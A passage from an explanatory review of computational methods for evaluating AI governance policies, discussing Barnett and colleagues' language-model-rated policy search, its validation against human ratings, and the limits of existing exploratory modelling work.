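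When the algorithm searched for one package to address all three harms, with equal weights on the goals, 73 percent of the actions it chose came from the list for political manipulation, and only two actions came from the list for unemployment. A government that searches for one package against several threats may therefore neglect a threat whose remedies do little for the others.

Barnett and colleagues checked the language model's ratings against those of 109 people in the United States. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The model's ratings did not match one demographic group significantly better than another. These results are encouraging for a model meant to reproduce average opinion, although the test covered only 18 stories.

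The check does not establish that the policies would work. People and models can agree about a story's severity even if the story is wrong about the policy's effect. A language model asked to imagine a world with a new safeguard may write one in which the safeguard succeeds. A correlation between ratings of individual stories also does not directly test the difference between two versions, which is what the algorithm uses. Barnett and colleagues say they measured perceived reductions in harm, and they recommend the method only as a starting point for further assessment.

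### Is there any exploratory modelling of AI governance?

In 2026 an advocate of exploratory modelling wrote that they had seen no computational work of this kind on AI governance. The studies above come close in different ways. Barnett and colleagues, for example, used a computer to search a huge number of policy packages, but tested each on only three stories per harm. Exploratory modelling would also vary facts about the world, such as how quickly companies comply or how capable attackers are.

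Jones varied the facts when he simulated how much to spend on AI risk, so the claim is too strong if it covers every computational model. But he did not compare defences with each other, look for a policy that performs acceptably across the simulated draws, or look for the conditions under which a particular defence fails.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares several scenarios with different costs from AI risks. The scenarios illustrate how a small advantage in resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from accidents, could grow into a large competitive advantage for a country. This is relevant to whether resilience is worth investing in, but a few scenarios cannot replace the thousands of runs that robust decision making usually involves.

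A narrower version of the claim holds up better, which is that none of these studies tests competing AI defences across a large ensemble of futures and then identifies when each one fails. Mengesha and colleagues compare competing options but use hand-made ratings, Barnett and colleagues carry out a search but cover few futures, and Jones uses many draws but doesn't compare competing options.

Combining their methods would still not produce reliable payoffs. If a modeller turned the pilot's ratings into numbers and ran them through 10,000 futures, the results would depend on what a few raters believed about 13 capabilities. The modeller could see which of those beliefs determine the ranking, but would need evidence from outside the model to learn whether they are right, such as how long a government takes to cut off an AI system in a realistic exercise.
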